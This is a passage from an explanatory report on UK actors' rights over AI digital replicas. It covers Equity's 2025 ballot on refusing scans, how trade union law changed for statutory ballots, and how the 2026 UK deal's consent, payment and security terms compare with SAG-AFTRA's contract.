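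The letter's claim that there are currently "no protections in place" is wrong as worded. Making or sharing fake intimate images without consent is already a crime in the UK, and a famous actor has a reasonable case against a false advertisement. Enser's wording, that performers have "no direct protections" against replicas, is more accurate. The signatories had better grounds for saying that performers need a right that does not depend on finding a copied recording.

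Equity's full proposal, as Inquisitr described it, has two parts. Professional performers would get a property right, which they could license for agreed uses and periods. Everyone, including performers, could object to unauthorised replicas and false attribution. The actor in the history video would no longer have to prove copying, fame or deception, and should only have to show that the voice was recognisably the actor's and that the stranger had no permission.

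The two parts deal with different problems. A woman whose face appears in an abusive video wants it removed, while an actor may be happy to license a replica and object only to the price. The UK government noted a similar division in a Danish proposal, which would create one right over replicas of artists' performances and another for the general public. Most US states already protect the commercial value of a person's identity, but the rules vary and there was no federal right.

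Equity was one of several groups asking for a change. In August about 80 people signed an open letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham as part of a campaign to give everyone in Britain ownership of their voice (The Anglo-Celt's *Hugh Bonneville among stars backing campaign against AI voice cloning*). The law firm Mills & Reeve also campaigned for separate legislation on faces, voices and likenesses (Business Quarter's *Deepfake campaign demands stronger identity rights* (2026)). After Equity's letter, the intellectual property expert Hayleigh Bosher started a petition for a "publicity right", according to Noizii's *UK Petition Launched for Personality Rights Protection* (2026).

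In *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, the MP Chi Onwurah proposed a bill that would ban anyone from creating a "digital twin" of a person without explicit consent, to the standard the UK GDPR sets for sensitive data. Her definition also covered the profiles that technology companies build to predict people's behaviour. The bill would therefore address more than replicas of performers, but it would also draw many more companies into the debate.

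### Free expression and cost

Film and television producers generally told the government that existing law was adequate if it was properly enforced. The Motion Picture Association, which represents American studios, warned that even a narrow law on unauthorised replicas could discourage storytelling and parody. Pact also advised against legislation and asked for transparency about AI training instead. Producers may not all have agreed, however. Their trade bodies were among the groups that later met officials, and the government recorded general agreement at those meetings that current legislation was insufficient, without naming the organisations.

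A personality right without exceptions would let public figures veto some portrayals of themselves. This is a serious concern for parody, which works only if the audience recognises the target, because few politicians would license a sketch that mocks them. In drama, a human actor in make-up can play a living prime minister without asking, and it is not obvious why a producer should need permission to use software instead of make-up. News reporting raises a similar problem, since a broadcaster that shows a fake speech to expose it is using a replica without permission.

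Exceptions could deal with much of this. The 1988 Act already has exceptions to both copyright and performers' rights for parody and news reporting. The 2025 version of the NO FAKES bill, which would create a US federal right over replicas, listed exceptions for news, documentaries and satire. Producers would still have to judge in advance whether a court would accept a scene as parody, and a cautious lawyer might advise cutting it. That is a reason to draft the exceptions carefully, but it does not seem enough to justify leaving the actor in the history video without a claim.

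Equity's inclusion of "mannerisms" and "movements" is harder to defend. Many performers share a way of walking or pausing, and actors learn from one another. Voices can be similar too, and an overly broad right could stop someone who naturally sounds like a star from selling recordings of their own voice. The AI company Anthropic asked the government to avoid rules so broad that they would impede "new creativity and expression". Berry and Huang, lawyers at Linklaters, noted that a new right could change how people control their likeness in media and entertainment well beyond AI. Requiring the whole replica to be recognisable as one person would reduce this risk, but would not cover some of the blended characters that worried SAG-AFTRA.

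The cost of a personality right is difficult to judge, and the government gave no estimate in its discussion of replicas. Producers would have to clear more material, websites would have to handle more complaints, and individuals would have to pay for lawyers if a website refused to act. Warner Music and Sony Music told the government that people had uploaded several thousand unauthorised voice clones of their artists to streaming services, and that the companies' removal requests had mixed success. If companies of that size struggle, a supporting actor would need a cheap, quick procedure to benefit from the right.

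According to the UK government, some performers also wanted a right that they could never assign to anybody else, while organisations that represent performers commercially often wanted it to be assignable. A right that actors can sell is worth more to a star with a good agent, but most others could end up signing it away in the standard contract, along with the consents they already give. Equity's plan to limit licences to agreed uses and periods would reduce that danger. But a producer could still require a broad licence as a condition of the job, and an actor who refused alone could lose the part.

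## The ballot on refusing to be scanned

Equity asked performers whether they would refuse to be scanned as a group, because a performer who refuses alone is in a weak position. Voting opened on Thursday 4 December 2025 and closed at noon two weeks later. Fleming announced the result at 1pm at the union's headquarters in Covent Garden, before reporters and members holding placards.

### The question and the result

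Equity asked members if they were willing to refuse digital scanning on set to win "adequate AI protections", according to Wiggin's *AI in Film and TV*. The question did not mention a strike, although some news reports called it a strike vote. The question also did not define "adequate", so Equity could decide later which terms were good enough.

The union recommended a yes vote. Televisual's *Equity to ballot members on AI protections* quoted Fleming asking why a performer should agree to a scan if producers could not guarantee that they would use the performer's likeness and work only with consent. Refusing scans was mainly a way to put pressure on producers. It would not have solved the whole problem, because producers would still have had ordinary footage that could be used to train an AI model.

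Equity balloted its actors, stunt performers and dancers who had worked under a Pact agreement since 2021. It had never balloted this whole section of its membership before. Of the 7,732 people eligible, 75.1% voted, and 99.6% of those said yes, according to InPublishing's *Equity announces indicative ballot results on AI protections for performers*.

On those figures, about 5,800 members voted. About 5,780 said yes and between 20 and 26 said no. More than 1,900 did not vote, so roughly 75% of everyone eligible said they were prepared to refuse. That is a fairer measure of support than 99.6%, which leaves out the members who did not vote.

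Sources differ slightly on the size of the electorate. IBC also gave 7,732, but Screen Daily and Televisual gave 7,746. The difference changes the estimated number of votes by only about ten. The lower number may be a correction, because Screen Daily published its figure with rounded percentages on the day of the result, and InPublishing published more exact percentages the following week. Neither outlet mentioned a correction, though.

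Equity had in mind "action short of a strike", in which people keep working but refuse part of the work. Performers who refused scans would still have turned up, acted and expected their fees. This would have cost members less than a strike, but it would also have done less damage to most producers.

### What lawful action would have required

A union can run an indicative ballot like December's largely as it chooses, because the result has no legal effect. To call industrial action lawfully, it must first win a statutory ballot, which has detailed rules on notice, turnout and timing. Several of these rules changed on 18 February 2026, a month after Pact's offer, when parts of the Employment Rights Act 2025 came into force in England, Scotland and Wales. The comparison below relies mainly on two UK government documents, the transition guidance *Trade union law* and the *Factsheet* on repealing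 most of the Trade Union Act 2016.

| Rule | January 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the ballot to employers | At least 7 days before voting opens | Still 7 days, but with less information |
| Voting method | Post | Post, electronic voting or, in some cases, voting at the workplace |
| Minimum turnout | 50% of those entitled to vote | Still 50%, with repeal planned |
| Votes needed | A majority of those voting | Unchanged |
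| Notice of the action to employers | 14 days, or 7 if the employer agrees | 10 days |
| Length of the mandate | 6 months, or up to 9 if the employer agrees | 12 months |
| Employees' automatic protection from dismissal | Broadly the first 12 weeks of action | No time limit |

The turnout rule has outlasted the other restrictions. Parliament has provided for its repeal, but ministers must first consider how electronic and workplace voting affect ballots, according to Slaughter and May's *From roadmap to reality*. Those methods became available on 25 August 2026, and the law firm Penningtons confirmed in *August's changes to statutory balloting* (2026) that the existing thresholds still applied. On 4 December, Mahmood reported in *Union leaders urge business secretary to scrap 50% turnout rule* (2026) that the heads of Unite and Unison, two of Britain's largest unions, wanted the rule gone.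 The government still intended to finish its assessment first.

Equity would probably have met the turnout requirement in early 2026, though turnout would likely have fallen somewhat. The law then required almost all statutory ballots to take place solely by post, as Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* explained, and actors are often away from home. But a statutory ballot of the same 7,732 people would have needed only 3,866 votes, so Equity could have met the requirement even if a third of December's voters had stayed away.

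The change in the law also gave Equity a reason not to rush. If it had abandoned the talks on 20 January and notified producers of a statutory ballot that day, voting could have opened on 27 January. If voting had lasted two weeks, as in December, and Equity had given notice of action as soon as it closed, members could have started refusing scans on 24 February. Their mandate would have expired in August unless the producers agreed to extend it.

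If Equity had waited until 18 February to open the same two-week ballot, members could have started refusing scans on 14 March and kept their mandate for a year. Lawyers knew the change was coming, and Irwin Mitchell warned in *Navigating Trade Union reform* that the new law would not extend older mandates. Negotiating for a few more weeks would therefore have done Equity little harm and strengthened its threat. There is no public evidence that this influenced its decision to keep talking.

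Organising the ballot would have been harder than these dates suggest. Equity would have had to notify individual production companies, because notices go to employers and Pact is a trade body that does not hire the actors. By law, only members whom the union expected to call on to take action could vote. Equity's December electorate included anyone who had worked under a Pact agreement at any time in nearly five years, and many of them would have had no current job with a Pact producer. Fleming spoke of action on "upcoming productions", but some had probably not hired their casts yet. Equity did not explain publicly how it would choose the productions or draw up the list of voters.

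### What a performer risked by refusing

When voting opened, Equity said the December ballot would not legally protect members who refused a scan. How much this mattered to a performer would have depended on any scanning terms in their contract.

In January Fleming described a common situation to BBC Radio 4 (quoted by C21Media). Performers arrive on set, and someone tells them to get into the booth and sign a rider, an addition to their contract, without speaking to their agent or the union. A performer who declines to sign is turning down a new term and has probably not broken the existing contract. The producer might still argue that a general duty to cooperate with the production covers scanning, and few actors would want that argument on the first day of a job.

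Other performers have already agreed to be scanned, for example through broad clauses like those Olivia Williams tried to remove from her contracts. If they then refuse, they are probably in breach of contract. The producer could withhold some of their pay or end the engagement, and might claim for the cost of a delay.

If Equity had told them to refuse, the producer could also have sued the union for inducing a breach of contract. The main legal purpose of a statutory ballot is to protect the union from that kind of claim. A union that wins one and gives proper notice is immune, and the UK government calls the resulting action "protected industrial action". A performer's breach of contract is still a breach, however, and statutory voting papers carry a warning that members who take part may be breaking their contracts.

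Even after a successful statutory ballot, the law would have protected actors less well than it protects employees such as bus drivers. The strongest safeguard is the right to claim unfair dismissal, which only employees have. Actors are usually self-employed for tax purposes and work on short engagements. Many are probably "workers" in law, a status that brings rights such as paid holiday but no general protection from unfair dismissal. Even with that protection, an actor on a ten-day contract would gain little from a tribunal claim months later.

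The law also didn't protect workers from detriments, which are penalties short of dismissal such as losing shifts or privileges, for taking part in a lawful strike. In April 2024 the UK Supreme Court found that this lack of protection was incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, but the gap still existed in January 2026. A producer could have punished a performer for joining a lawful refusal, for instance by cutting their part, without breaking any specific rule.

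The 2025 Act created a new right against detriment for striking, in section 236A of the 1992 trade union legislation, which covers workers as well as employees. According to the UK Labour Law Blog (2026), ministers consulted from 26 February on whether to ban a closed list of detriments or every detriment except deductions from wages. In June they chose the second option, so employers can still refuse to pay people for time on strike. Lewis Silkin's *All detrimental treatment for striking to be banned* (2026) reported that the ban was due to start on 30 October 2026.

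The new right restrains a worker's own employer, so it may not protect actors from what they have most reason to fear, that the next producer will not hire them. British law bans blacklists of people involved in union activity. But a casting director who simply remembers that someone was difficult about a scan has not compiled a list, and the performer would struggle to prove why the offers stopped.

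The risks of refusing varied widely between performers. A star halfway through filming could refuse fairly safely, because replacing them would mean reshooting their scenes, but a newcomer with two lines had no such security. The actor Adrian Lester, who supported the ballot, said that young and early-career performers can find it hard to question being scanned, according to Morning Star.

### Whether the vote produced the offer

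Fleming said in January that members' "support and determination" had led to Pact's improved offer. For that to be right, members had to be ready to refuse scans, or at least look ready. Refusals also had to threaten producers with real harm, and producers had to take the threat seriously. Pact must then have sent its new wording because of that threat.

The 99.6% yes vote is weaker evidence that members were ready to refuse scanning than its margin suggests. Voting yes carried no risk and did not commit anyone to refuse. Members who wanted better terms had good reason to vote yes, even if they would have given in when a producer insisted. Members who never work on productions with scanning could also vote yes without expecting to act on it. The result therefore shows near-unanimous support among voters for Equity's demand, but not how many of them would have risked a job by refusing.

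Equity's own evidence adds to the doubt. Its supporters argued that performers needed protection because they felt unable to refuse a scan. If that was true in November, many would still have found it difficult to refuse in February. Work was also scarce. IBC reported research by the crew union Bectu that found nearly half of the television workforce was out of work.

Producers would have found a collective refusal harder to get around, though, because they can replace one extra who refuses a scan but not a whole cast. If Fleming's figure for union membership on these agreements was right, the members who voted yes were at least 56% of all the artists working on them, including non-members and members who did not vote. That is probably too few to guarantee that every production would face a refusal. But a production with many effects would have struggled to find a cast that included no yes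 voters, and a refusal by just one of its leads would have put it in difficulty.

The two sides disagreed most openly about how much a refusal would disrupt producers. Fleming said that work on special effects would stop if members declined scans, and that action would be "incredibly disruptive". Pact pointed out that most productions do not scan their cast. A refusal would therefore not have affected a typical British drama, but it would have seriously disrupted a studio that needed digital doubles for a stunt sequence the following week.

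Even there, "stop" is probably too strong. Effects companies can build some replicas from ordinary footage, and a production could postpone certain shots, hire more stunt performers or rewrite a scene. All of these take time or money, but refusal would have done far less damage than the American actors' strike of 2023, which Equity's warnings brought to mind. Actors then stopped working altogether for four months, much of that time alongside striking writers, and Hollywood production nearly halted.

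Many of the productions most exposed were probably American, and after the vote Fleming addressed his demands to "the US streamers" as well as Pact. This complicates the argument, because the companies with the most to lose may not have been the ones Pact was negotiating for. Those companies could have urged Pact to settle, but no report shows that they did.

It is hard to tell from producers' statements how seriously they took the threat. Pact gave C21Media nearly the same statement in January as it had given Screen Daily on the day of the result. Adrian Wootton of the British Film Commission stressed that the results "remain indicative", but he offered to help within hours. The commission's job includes attracting foreign productions to Britain, and his quick offer suggests he thought the dispute could do harm.

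December's vote could put pressure on producers if they believed that Equity could win a statutory ballot and that some well-known actors would then refuse to be scanned, even if they doubted that 5,780 people would. The turnout was better evidence than the yes vote that Equity could win. Nobody had known whether this section of the membership would vote in large numbers, because Equity had never asked them to. Turnout reached 75% in two weeks, well above the 50% that the law requires in a statutory ballot. A cautious producer with an expensive shoot planned for the spring could reasonably have preferred not to risk a statutory ballot and the refusals that might follow.

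The timing favours Fleming's explanation of why Pact moved. Pact's office closed on the evening after the result and reopened on 5 January, according to the notice above Rumney's message to members. The new wording arrived two weeks later, on the last day Equity had allowed. By contrast, Pact had taken more than a year to make its first counterproposal on AI.

Pact also seems to have changed its position. When voting opened, its spokesperson told Televisual that replicas and other altered performances were "not in dispute at all", because the two sides had agreed on a mechanism for consent and payment. The remaining issue was the use of data to create new content. The spokesperson said no Pact members were doing this, and Pact proposed to discuss protections as the technology developed. Six weeks later, Pact sent what Equity called improved wording on AI protections that had been in dispute.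 If Equity described the wording accurately, Pact had either become willing to put more in writing about data or improved terms it had regarded as settled.

There are other possible explanations for the change, however. The talks were already due to resume in January, and negotiators often bring new drafts to a scheduled meeting. They also tend to hold back concessions until a deadline, so an offer on the last day is to be expected. And if the talks were as constructive as Pact had told its members, some improvement might have come in January without a vote.

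These explanations partly depend on the ballot. Equity's deadline mattered because the union had said what would follow if Pact missed it, and the December turnout made that warning credible. The British Film Commission's offer to help was also a response to the result. But the word "constructive" is limited evidence for either side. Pact used it before anyone had voted, and a trade body would want to reassure its members that talks were going well. Fleming also had a reason to tell Equity's members that their vote had worked, since he might soon need them to vote again.

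The vote probably led Pact to offer more, or to offer it sooner, than it otherwise would have. The evidence does not show that Pact would have made no improved offer without the vote. Neither side has released Pact's drafts from before and after 18 December, which could settle much of this question, particularly if an earlier draft already contained the January concessions.

The ballot is also a poor explanation for the final agreement ten months later. Equity does not appear to have held a statutory ballot in between, even though the law became more favourable to it in February and again in August. After SAG-AFTRA's new contract in June 2026, Fleming argued instead that the American terms had set a floor, and that Pact and the streamers now had to propose a package that met it, as Wiggin reported. American studios had by then accepted stronger AI terms at home, which made it harder for producers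 to argue that such terms were unworkable in Britain.

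## Consent, payment and security for digital replicas

The American terms that Fleming called a floor came out of talks between SAG-AFTRA and the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the Hollywood studios and streaming companies. According to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026), the talks began on 9 February, broke off on 15 March, resumed on 27 April and led to a tentative agreement on 2 May.

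In April, Equity sent a delegation to Los Angeles that attended several negotiating meetings and met separately with producers covered by the Pact agreement, according to The Canary's *Equity congratulates SAG-AFTRA and says AI standards must become UK benchmark* (2026). If the delegates sat in on formal sessions, they must have done so in the final week, because there were none earlier in April. The separate meetings may have been more useful, because those producers were presumably American companies that also film in Britain, and Equity could ask them directly why they would accept a term in one country and resist it in the other.

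SAG-AFTRA's members finished voting on 4 June. Of the ballots returned, 91.42% were in favour, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). Se-kyung, citing the trade publication Deadline, put turnout at 19.25%, so fewer than 18% of eligible members voted yes. Turnout in Equity's indicative ballot had been almost four times as high. But *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) described American negotiations without drama and a ratification that almost everyone expected. The low turnout is therefore weak evidence of what members thought of the AI terms, and the important fact for Equity was that the studios had signed them.

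The American contract suited Equity as a benchmark partly because some of the same companies work under both sets of terms. Pact had also made the comparison itself in December 2025, when it defended its offer by saying that performers in other countries already had such terms. The obvious model at the time was the American contract of 2023, so when the studios improved that contract, Pact's argument began to favour Equity. *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, by the employers' law firm Jackson Lewis, described new AI terms for Hollywood's writers and directors as well, and told employers to expect more bargaining on the subject.

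Equity promised in June to accept "no less than the global industry standard". Fleming also wanted Pact and the streamers to set out how the American terms would apply to the British agreements. This would take some work because the American rules depend on American job categories and arbitration procedures. In November Fleming told Creamer that the resulting deal had "the best AI provisions in the business". The published British replica terms match the American contract on several points, but none clearly goes further.

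### The British and American terms

Equity's public summary confirms that the November deal protects performers' digital likeness, but the summary leaves out the detailed terms. Those come from a Guardian report of 17 November, which EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026) summarised. A short item from the same day, Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026), quoted some of the wording.

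The table's UK column therefore relies only on press reports. "Not mentioned" means that neither EconoTimes nor Cedar News reported a term on that point, though the deal may contain one. The American column relies mainly on the Association of Talent Agents' summary of the 2026 changes and SAG-AFTRA's guidance on the underlying 2023 rules.

| Subject | UK deal, November 2026 (press reports only) | SAG-AFTRA contract after the 2026 changes |
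|---|---|---|
| Scope of consent | One specific project | New consent for any other project |
| Information for the performer | Not mentioned | A "reasonably specific description" of each intended use |
| Payment | Due when a producer uses the replica; amount not mentioned | Broadly the same as for performing in person; usually a further payment for another project |
| Reason for a scan | Not mentioned | Producer must have one but need not volunteer it |
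| No-scan replicas | Not mentioned | Same protection as replicas made from scans |
| Dubbing with a replica | Not mentioned | Consent needed if filming starts on or after 1 July 2027 |
| Access to files | Only people with a legitimate business need | Same, plus reasonable efforts to prevent misuse |
| Transfer to another company | Not mentioned | First producer normally stays responsible |
| Use during a strike | Banned where the use requires consent | Same, if the performer could refuse to work |

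Two of the reported British terms use the same words as the American summary: the phrase "legitimate business need" and the strike ban, which applies "in any circumstance where consent is required for such use". The drafters probably started from the American text. If so, the full deal may include other clauses copied from it, and the contracts could differ less than the table suggests, but the shared wording isn't enough to establish any particular clause.

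### Permission for one project

Under the reported British terms, contracts will make clear that producers get only project-specific consent to use a digital replica. This covers one named production, so the producer has to ask again for the next. Blanket consent, by contrast, is a single permission, often in the first contract, that covers any later use of the replica.

The difference was central to the American strike of 2023. According to the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, the studios had wanted to scan extras, pay them for half a day's work and then use the replicas for any purpose. The studios disputed this account at the time. Performers object to such blanket consent because an extra who gives it is selling an unknown number of future appearances for a single fee, when nobody can say what they will be worth.

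A performer can have the right to project-specific consent without owning the replica. SAG-AFTRA told members in a bulletin that the employer owns whatever it makes in connection with a film, including replicas. An American actor therefore cannot take a replica from one studio and license it to another, but can veto its use elsewhere, including in the first studio's next film. The union compared this to the reuse of clips, where a producer owns the footage but must still get the performer's consent and pay for it. Nothing in the reports of the British deal suggests that performers there would own their replicas either.

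How much a British performer gains depends on what counts as a "project". A feature film is clearly one project, but in television the word could mean an episode, a series or a programme that runs for ten years. Neither published account defines it.

Permission can also be very broad within one project. A clause allowing "any use of a replica in this series" would let the producer invent scenes that the actor never discussed. For most supporting actors, this may be a more realistic worry than reuse in another production, since few of them will play a character that anyone wants to revive. Limiting consent to one project helps them only if the contract also specifies what the replica will do in it.

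### What makes consent informed

The American contract addresses this by regulating how producers ask for consent. Consent to a replica made with the performer's participation must be explicit and signed or initialled, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Artificial Intelligence Terms of SAG-AFTRA TV Theatrical Contract* (2023). It must also be separate from the contract's other permissions, according to a summary by the Production Guild, a membership body for film and television production workers. SAG-AFTRA told members that producers could no longer bury consent in the fine print and must give a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use each time they use the replica.

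If a clause describes a digital double falling from a roof in the fourth episode, an actor and an agent can judge whether the shot is acceptable and what to charge for it. That clause would surely satisfy the American rule. A clause that covers "stunts and other scenes as required" gives them almost no information and probably would not satisfy it. Many real clauses will fall between these two. Scripts change during filming, so a rule that demanded every detail in advance would force producers to keep getting new signatures. The word "reasonably" allows for such changes, though it leads to some argument over how much change is allowed. The rule resembles the nudity riders that Olivia Williams suggested as a model.

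In June 2026 Equity's members unanimously approved a new collective agreement for programmes made for S4C, the Welsh-language broadcaster. It bars producers from digitally recreating, reusing or exploiting performers' voices, likenesses and performances without "prior informed consent and appropriate contractual safeguards", as Morning Star put it. The agreement lasts until 31 December 2027. According to Wiggin, Equity called it one of the first in the UK to set specific rules on AI in television.

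The Welsh wording also covers the reuse of performances, whereas published accounts of the Pact deal discuss only replicas. The word "prior" is useful because it means a producer cannot make the replica first and ask for approval once the scene is finished. But Morning Star did not report what a producer must tell a performer for consent to count as informed, or which safeguards are appropriate.

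The agreement shows that some British producers could accept a consent rule five months before Pact's deal. It is weaker evidence of how such a rule would work on large productions. Programmes for S4C mostly have modest budgets and probably involve scanning few performers, so the producers may have given up little by agreeing.

Neither account of the Pact deal mentions a duty to describe the intended use. If the full text has none, an actor could give valid permission for a project while knowing almost nothing about how the replica would be used in it. Data protection law would still require the producer to explain how it uses the actor's personal data, but that explanation can be general, and it often comes in a privacy notice that few actors are likely to read on the first day of filming.

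### Payment for use

Under the American contract, a producer who uses a replica in place of a performer generally has to pay the performer as if they had worked in person. The entertainment lawyer Tara Aaron-Stelluto, quoted in Backstage's *Unpacking SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Regulations*, said that a producer who used an AI-generated Nicole Kidman would still have to pay her.

Her other example is *An American Pickle* (2020), in which Seth Rogen played two members of the same family. If Rogen had acted one role while his digital replica played the other in the same scene, he would have earned nothing extra for the replica, because he was already being paid to work. The rule therefore protects a performer's income, but it doesn't give them a second wage for a second role or help another actor who might have played that role.

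If a producer pays about the same fee for a replica as for the performer, using the replica can save on travel, scheduling and insurance but not on the performer's wages. The producer then has less reason to use a digital double for an ordinary scene that the actor could easily play, though a dangerous stunt would still be worth doing digitally.

For a replica that the producer did not make, such as one an actor already owns and licenses, the 2023 American contract required consent and contributions to the union's benefit funds but left the fee to negotiation. The 2026 contract sets the minimum fee at the minimum rate for a day's acting, according to the Association of Talent Agents. It also requires residuals, the American term for payments when a production is shown again or sold on, if a human performance of the same kind would have earned them.

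EconoTimes reported that British performers would receive payment when producers use their replicas, but it gave no rate and did not say whether the work would count towards secondary payments. If the deal sets no minimum fee, a little-known actor may have to take whatever the producer offers, while a star can still negotiate a good price. Equity may then need to return to the subject in the next round, as SAG-AFTRA did.

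### Reasons for a scan

The 2026 American contract requires a producer to have an "articulable business reason" for asking a performer to agree to a replica scan, but the producer does not have to disclose that reason automatically. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* listed the rule among the main AI additions.

The test is easy to meet, since a producer only needs to be able to state a reason connected with its business. The possible need for a double in a chase scene would probably qualify. Scanning everyone in case a use turns up later seems less likely to, so the rule should discourage producers from scanning a whole cast out of habit. The rule's weakness is that the producer can keep the reason secret. Performers who aren't told the reason can't judge it, and those who ask may look difficult before filming has started.

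Pact would have found it awkward to oppose a stronger British version, because it said in December 2025 that producers already told performers when and why they were scanning them. If so, a duty to disclose the reason would require very little of its members. But Fleming's description of performers being sent to the booth on arrival suggests that some producers would have had to change their behaviour. Neither published account of the November deal mentions such a duty.

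### Replicas made from footage

The 2026 American contract applies the same consent and payment rules to replicas made with or without scans. The reported British terms refer to "digital replicas" in general, which is most naturally read as including replicas made from footage, but the phrase alone does not guarantee that. The 2023 American contract also protected "digital replicas", yet its definition required the performer to take part physically. The British definition will decide whether the consent rule covers replicas made without scans, which are the cheapest to make and likely to become the most common.

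### Access to the files

A stored replica can do harm even if the producer never uses it again, because someone else might copy it. The British terms reportedly limit access to people with a legitimate business need. An effects artist working on the actor's scenes has such a need, but a curious employee or a supplier who wants to test new software on the replica does not.

American producers must also make "commercially reasonable efforts" to protect replicas from unauthorised access, use or copying. This flexible standard helps small companies that cannot afford a studio's security. It also means that a leak alone does not prove that a producer broke the rule. The performer would have to show that the producer's precautions were inadequate, and performers rarely know what those precautions were.

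A separate rule in the 2026 contract bars producers from using fingerprints, palm prints and iris scans for purposes unrelated to the film, except where security equipment requires them, such as a fingerprint lock. The rule does not list faces and voices, so performers depend on the replica rules to protect those.

A producer that transfers a replica to another company can pass on its responsibility for the performer's protections only if SAG-AFTRA approves the new owner's finances and the new owner promises in writing to follow the rules, including the performer's right to take a dispute to arbitration. The union must reply within 21 days and may not refuse approval unreasonably. Without these conditions, a performer could discover years later that the company that made the promises no longer exists, because film-makers often set up a company for one production and wind it down afterwards.

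A British actor has the same problem, and neither published account mentions a transfer rule. The lack of a deletion safeguard, reported by Inquisitr, makes this more serious. A replica that nobody has to delete may outlast both the production company and the deal, which would end on 31 December 2029. The restrictions in an actor's own contract would probably continue after that date, but if the company has closed, there may be nobody left to follow them.

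### Use during a strike

Striking performers put pressure on employers by making it impossible to film. If producers could use replicas in their place, scans that actors had agreed to months earlier would help break their own strike. Both contracts address this risk.

The strike ban covers any use that requires consent, so it should apply even if an actor has already consented. A producer with signed permission for a replica would have to wait until the strike was over to use it. Producers can continue with any use that never required consent, so every exemption from the consent rules is also an exemption from the ban.

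The American rule's second condition is that the performer could refuse to work. Cedar News did not quote an equivalent in the British deal. British law does not let a union call its members out in sympathy with another union's dispute, so an actor on an Equity contract might have no lawful right to refuse work during an American strike. If the British deal has the same condition, the producer could argue that the ban did not apply to that actor's replica.

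A more immediate uncertainty is what counts as a strike. Equity's December ballot was about action short of a strike. If the clause applies only when performers stop work altogether, a producer could use footage to make replicas of performers who refuse to be scanned. Performers who had not yet given permission for replicas could still withhold it, but in the kind of dispute Equity had threatened, the strike clause would not protect those who had already signed.

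### One actor and two series

The clauses affect one another. For example, suppose an actor takes a supporting role in a British thriller whose first series starts filming in March 2027. The producer scans the actor for a car crash in the third episode, and the actor signs a permission for that series.

In September the producer starts filming a second series and wants to use the replica in a chase. Under the reported British terms, the producer needs new permission if the second series is a new project. It is more natural to read it as one, since a broadcaster orders each series separately and the actors usually agree new terms. But the producer might argue that the thriller is one continuing project, especially if the first contract included an option to bring the actor back. The actor's agent could prevent this dispute by writing "series one only" into the original permission.

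The American rules would give the actor a second ground for objecting. Even if both series counted as one project, a description of a car crash in the third episode does not cover a chase filmed six months later. A British actor could make the same objection only if the contract requires a description or the actor has negotiated one. In either country the producer should pay for using the replica in the chase, though it is unclear how much it would owe the British actor.

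The producer also sells the thriller to a French broadcaster. It wants to use software to speak the actor's lines in French, in the actor's own voice, and to reshape the lips to match. Under the American contract, whether this requires the actor's consent depends on when filming began. The producer could dub the first series without asking, because filming began before July 2027, but would need consent for the second.

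The British position is harder to predict because neither account mentions dubbing. The producer can fairly argue that the French version is part of the series the actor gave permission for. The actor can reply that permission for a car crash scene does not cover speaking French. Unless the full deal has a dubbing clause like the American one, the outcome would probably depend on the wording of the individual permission, and most actors will not have considered French dubbing when they signed it.

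Suppose the actor has agreed to the chase, but performers go on strike before the effects company finishes it. The producer cannot use the replica until the strike ends, even though it has signed permission. Under the American rules, the strike would also stop work on the chase, but the producer could keep dubbing the first series with the actor's replica because it never needed consent for that. It could also repair a line in the second series, as long as the change stayed within the script the actor received before performing the scene.

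### When refusing may cost the job

A sceptic could say that these rules regulate a choice most performers do not have. SAG-AFTRA accepts that a producer may hire someone else if a performer refuses to be scanned. An actor with rent due next week may sign any permission, however clear and specific. Knowing from the description what they are giving up does not make it easier to refuse.

The objection deserves to be taken seriously in Britain, where Equity (2026) reported strong support for AI protections in a members' survey published under a headline about the "precarity" of the creative workforce. The objection is even stronger for children, because a child cannot weigh up what a copy of their voice may be used for in 20 years, and the adult who signs may fear losing the part. Knapp (2026) reports in *UK Agents and Actors Rally Against AI Clauses in Contracts* that more than 900 people in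 the UK signed an open letter in June 2026 against AI clauses in child voice actors' contracts. The American contract now bans using a child's replica to show the child nude or in simulated sexual activity. This is one of the few replica rules that consent cannot override, and neither account of the British deal mentions a similar ban.

The terms weaken the objection in some ways, mostly by limiting what a performer gives up under pressure. Project-specific consent is probably the most important. An actor who agrees to a scan to get a job has agreed to its use only on that job. When the producer wants the replica for another production, the first job is over and the actor can refuse without losing it. Some pressure remains because the actor may hope to work for the same producer again, and it is just as strong as before if the producer makes the replica a condition of a part in the next series.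 But asking later is a real improvement for an actor whose character has died, or an extra whom nobody plans to rehire.

Payment also helps actors who had little choice about signing, because the producer cannot take their work for free. Giving notice before the actor accepts the part leaves an agent time to negotiate, which is difficult if the actor first sees the form at the scanning booth. The strike ban applies regardless of what performers signed, so it protects even those who gave permission because they felt they had to.

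None of this stops a producer from rejecting an actor who refuses the first scan. A stronger rule could forbid that, but it would cause trouble on productions that need a digital double, where hiring someone who will not be scanned might mean cutting a stunt or endangering someone. A compromise would let producers insist on a scan only for a scene they have already described to the performer. The American requirement of a business reason is a small step in that direction, but it would do more if producers had to give the reason without being asked.

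British performers face another risk because producers can change most standard terms by special stipulation. Neither account says whether the new replica terms would be among the few that producers cannot change. If they are not, a producer could pay above the minimum and ask the actor to accept blanket consent.

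## Synthetic performers and the preference for human performance

An actor who refuses to allow a replica, or asks too much for it, may lose the part to a synthetic performer, an AI-generated character not copied from any particular person. Replica rules give performers a veto and a fee, but no individual performer can claim either when the producer uses a synthetic one. The actors who might have played the part lose out, but they usually can't be identified because the producer never held auditions, so a contract can protect them only as a group, through their union.

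The American film contract of 2023 defined a synthetic performer as a character that was meant to pass for a real performer, and did, without being recognisable as any particular one. The character could not be voiced by a human or be a digital replica, and the producer could not have hired anyone for the role. According to the Association of Talent Agents, the 2026 contract keeps most of this definition but shortens the name to "Synthetic". Unions dislike calling such characters performers. *Support Artists Not Algorithms* recounts that Equity's Shannon Sailing told BBC radio that one such character was only an AI tool.

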